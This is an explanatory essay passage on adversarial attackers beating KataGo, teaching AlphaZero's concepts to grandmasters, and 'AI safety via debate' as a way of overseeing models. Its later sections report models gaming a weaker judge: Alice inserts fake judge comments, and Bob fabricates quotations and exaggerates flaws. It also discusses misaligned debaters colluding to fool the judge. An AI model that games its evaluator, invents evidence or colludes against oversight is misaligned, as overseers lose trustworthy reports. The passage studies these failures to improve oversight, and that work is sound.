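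### Repairs that don't generalize

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the repaired networks and tried two repairs of their own. One was the vision transformer, and in the other KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

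The new attackers still won many games when the defending program used 65,536 visits a move:

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 27% |
| More practice, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. Because each network faced a different attacker, the table doesn't show how the repairs compare. The two repairs based on extra training did make KataGo harder to beat. But the attacker from the ninth round had used only about a quarter as much computing as the network it was beating. Another attacker won 81 percent of its games against the same network with less than 5 percent as much computing as that network, though only when KataGo searched less.

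All four attackers in the table won by capturing rings, which differed in size, shape and what was inside. To a person these are versions of the same trick, all equally easy to stop. The repaired networks usually beat the version they had trained against and then lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring. The explanation people used to beat KataGo can therefore also protect a human player, but nobody has found an equally simple way to teach it to the network.

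Changing the network's design may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test on 24 recorded games, it cut the attack's success rate from about 70 to 24 percent. By September 2026, KataGo's volunteers were also training new transformer models, according to its website. No published study appears to have trained a fresh attacker against these models, and the result for the earlier transformer is a reason not to assume they are safe.

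A match in July 2026 shows how much the ring helps a player. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a head start of two stones and beat KataGo by two games to one, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin used no known trick. In the second game, Shin's opening quickly settled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a head start of nine stones. That bot used an older network and played under different conditions, but the difference between the two handicaps is eleven stones, which is very large.

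### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The ring explains one weakness. It is harder to explain why a program plays well in general, because its strength may come from many ideas at once. People can learn some of these ideas by studying its games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human Go players have improved by breaking with tradition since AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016. But people studying a game tend to notice ideas that resemble the ones they already have.

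Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers v. Their method has four steps:

1. They took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something it had learned only recently.
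2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity on the two lines. For ideas about preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose the right moves in new examples. To be sure that it had learned the concept and not just better chess, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
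4. They kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce v better than activity from human games, which removed another 27.1 percent of those that were left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts remained. The researchers turned these into puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, which is close to the top of world chess. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

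| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Going by these percentages and the number of puzzles, the four players together improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could drive it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The detour takes an extra move but draws Black's pawn forward, which leaves a weakness near the king. In one line, this weakness lets White give up its queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculation, and his or her score on that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

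The gain is encouraging but not conclusive. Schut and colleagues used random positions as a comparison for the student program but not for the grandmasters. A player who had just seen a dozen surprising answers might have become more willing to try odd moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The grandmasters also did not learn every concept. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but not in a later puzzle on the same concept.

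Even where the teaching worked, it explained less than the account of the ring did. The players learned from examples, much as the network had, and could sometimes apply a concept. The researchers could relate it to familiar ideas such as controlling space, but nobody reduced it to a rule that a reader could learn.

### The cost of recovering a strategy

Winning programs do not always have a strategy that a person can describe. Early in its training, the attacker regularly beat an old version of KataGo, but the team's expert found no consistent plan in those games. The ring became its main strategy only about halfway through training. Someone who studied the early wins could reasonably have concluded that they had no explanation, though the program's games a few months later would have provided one.

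Once a program wins repeatedly in the same way, one expert with the game records may be enough to explain it. Producing those records was the harder part, since training the attacker took about 2,200 processor days, or 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo had been public for three years by then, and professionals used it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. By contrast, the AlphaZero study needed access to the program's internals and a lot of time from some of the world's best players, and it recovered only a few ideas.

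Both studies also depended on a program that didn't change. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network as often as they liked while it learned nothing from its losses. A trading firm can't test a rival this way, because the rival keeps its network private and may change it overnight. But the firm can train an attacker against its own network in a realistic simulation, which might reveal a weakness before a competitor finds it. KataGo's history suggests that after repairing the weakness, the firm should train a new attacker against the network before trusting it.

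## Debates between AI systems before a weaker judge

A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move in Go is a good one, but can watch two professionals finish the game and then count the score. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising powerful AI systems in much the same way. Two systems argue about a question too hard for a person to answer alone, and the person decides which one wins. The proposal uses a contest between machines as a method of oversight, whereas in the earlier cases the contest was what owners and regulators had to oversee.

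Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would use these verdicts as rewards in training, so that the systems learn to give answers that hold up against an opponent's objections. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In an example by Irving and colleagues, two debaters advise a traveler on where to vacation, with Alice recommending Alaska and Bob recommending Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveler can follow this one line of argument without comparing every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection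 it knows.

The researchers tested the idea on a program that had to recognize handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could hide pixels but not fake them, so lying was harder than it would be in a debate conducted in words.

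The attacker that beat KataGo is a reason for caution when comparing debate with Go. It played at a beginner's level, but anyone judging by the score would have picked it as the stronger player. A debater could likewise win by exploiting a blind spot in its opponent or in the judge.

### Narrowing the dispute to one number

Debaters can bring a very long argument before a weak judge if they keep dividing it and continue with only the disputed part. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are in each half, and she answers 97 and 76. Bob knows the upper half has only 75, so he picks that half. Alice has to divide it again, and at least one of her new figures must be wrong.

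After ten divisions, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, perhaps 1,001. Alice has to say that it is prime, the judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. A range of a billion would take only 30 divisions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any problem an efficient debate can settle, the judge can decide by checking a number of places in the transcript that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

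In theory, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, could choose the right half only because he knew how many primes it contained.

### A hundred steps and one mistake

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which their team had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate, even for the opposing debater. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

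Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which every step must be right. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob has good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, so he knows the argument contains a mistake. But the rules require him to name a step, and he has only a 1 percent chance of naming the flawed one. Otherwise, the judge checks a sound step and Alice wins.

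It doesn't help to let Bob say only that some step must be wrong, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true conclusion:

| | Alice's conclusion is false | Alice's conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 1 of 100 | None |
| Alice's position | Every step is sound | Every step is sound |
| Bob's position | One step is wrong, but he can't find it | One step is wrong, but he can't find it |
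| Chance that one random check finds a mistake | 1% | 0% |

The false argument has one mistake in 100 steps, so each step, taken alone, is 99 percent likely to be right. A judge who asks only whether each step is believable will accept them all, along with the false conclusion. A judge who checks 50 steps at random will still miss the mistake half the time. Checking all 100 would find it, but then the judge would no longer need a debate.

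The transcript of this debate is complete, and Bob may have an excellent explanation of why the conclusion is false, but no participant can say which step of the argument is wrong.

Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A person who cannot determine whether A is true cannot tell which step is wrong. Alice can then defend each step in the same way. Each round doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one mistake, so after seven rounds she has 128 steps, one of which is wrong.

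Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without finding its factors. Alice argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors.

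They don't expect this trick to fool a judge, since Bob could explain that the test is much easier to trust than Alice's claims about factors. They found no such giveaway in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long. The debaters wrote out about 30 steps of one before they had finished half of it. An expert may distrust an argument because similar ones have turned out badly before, but that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

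A judge can still rely on arguments that are short, or that fail only if many steps are wrong. For example, if it would take 20 bad steps out of 100 to overturn a conclusion, ten random checks would find at least one bad step about 90 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments like these.

### Letting Bob give odds

One reply is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But this loses the main advantage of dividing the argument, which was that nobody had to write all of it out.

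Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the division but change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of these claims being true or false.
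3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can check.

Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, it compares each of Bob's estimates with his more detailed estimates in the next round.

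In the 100-step example, Bob can now say exactly what he knows. The conclusion is false, and each step is 99 percent likely to be right. These estimates fit together if exactly one step is wrong. Alice might pick a step at random and say that 99 percent is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if it is the wrong one, so on average she gains:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She could do better only by finding the mistake, which she can't do either. Bob has stopped her from gaining from a false argument even though nobody knows where the mistake is.

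But a dishonest Bob could give the same odds against a true argument. If all 100 steps are sound, an honest Alice gains 0.01 each time she says that Bob's estimate is too low, but with a million steps she would gain only a millionth, which is too little to train on. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, so that slight doubts about each part cannot overturn the whole. If each claim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ.

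A chain of 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1 percent doubt about each step is enough to undermine the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to be off by an average of 25 percentage points on the favorable studies, and Alice could exploit an error that large.

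### What the proof covers

The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest provers. In the first, if Alice can answer every claim in her argument correctly, the argument is stable, and the debate breaks claims down d times, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. When ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 1/256. In the second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable and full of hidden mistakes.

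Bob can reduce the error by doing more computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's. This is true in the complexity-theory sense, which ignores constant factors, but those factors may be large. The bound on Bob's work grows with the inverse square of the error, so keeping the error to a tenth of 1/256 contributes a factor of about 6.6 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so a real debate would have to spread the 100 steps over several rounds.

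The protocol rejects a true conclusion if it has no stable argument. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it means that a sound proof with a million delicate steps could be rejected. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

The proof shows that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them, just as simple bidding programs may never find an advertising market's equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities were near 50 percent, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones.

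Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were too weak for the task. They say the result does not refute the theory, and they did not test arguments with hidden mistakes.

### What debates did for judges

Other experiments have tested simpler debates, in which the judge reads the arguments and chooses between two answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

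| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since having an opponent makes skill at arguing useful to the judge.

Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave facts to judges who could not read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but the adviser was wrong half the time, which the researchers acknowledge makes it a weak comparison. Where the judge could see everything that the debaters saw, debate was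 little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also mentions mostly negative results from having language models debate computer code before people who could not program.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker judge and when it doesn't. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the solver. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

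In the pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked solutions much less often once it could read a critic's opinion, and it summarized that opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on a debate. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

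Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average when the two systems worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did about 3 percent worse when the systems worked together.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and several language models. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Every judge answered once before the debate and once after it:

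| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy started below 50 percent partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. A single adviser did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but left them only slightly more accurate than chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3 percent accuracy.

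Among the models, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant, while the changes for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. A debate can therefore leave a judge worse off than no debate. Gemma saw the same questions with and without a debate, and its accuracy fell from nearly three quarters without one to about half after three turns from each side.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. A panel of identical judges may therefore increase confidence in a verdict without making it more accurate. The simulated courts that use one model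 for every role could have a similar weakness.

### Training with a critic that may lie

Most of these judges read debates between models that had not been trained to debate, although the original proposal was about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate, while training single advisers did not. The greater worry is that a system has many chances to discover what fools the judge over a long training run.

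Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate before a weaker judge at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems. A model called Alice solved a problem, and a weaker model judged her answer eight times. Her reward was the share of verdicts in her favor. In the debate version, an opponent called Bob criticized the solution before it was judged, and his reward was the share of verdicts against her. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

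Without Bob, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. The judge's scores kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded her for truly correct answers. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy with Bob then held steady, which matters more because a developer could not tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

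Bob learned to point out skipped steps, but he also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capital letters to declare Alice's mistakes catastrophic. In early runs with no word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. When they deliberately weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal then improved her accuracy.

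Instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because he received more reward for attacking them. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side was right. He learned this slowly, although in another test the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Even a debater who recognizes a lie can find it hard to refute if the judge is stubborn or inconsistent.

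In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters less than it seems. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This makes sense as a way to train Alice, but Bob may have won with an objection he invented, so his critique is an unreliable explanation of why she lost.

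The method also depends on the debaters opposing each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two systems that are already misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, could cooperate to fool the judge. The programs in the pricing and trading experiments learned to stop competing without exchanging messages, and debaters exchange messages throughout. In debate training, one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can benefit from a deal within a single debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore suggest starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, training them by debate, and occasionally running a full debate once they are in use to catch bad behavior.
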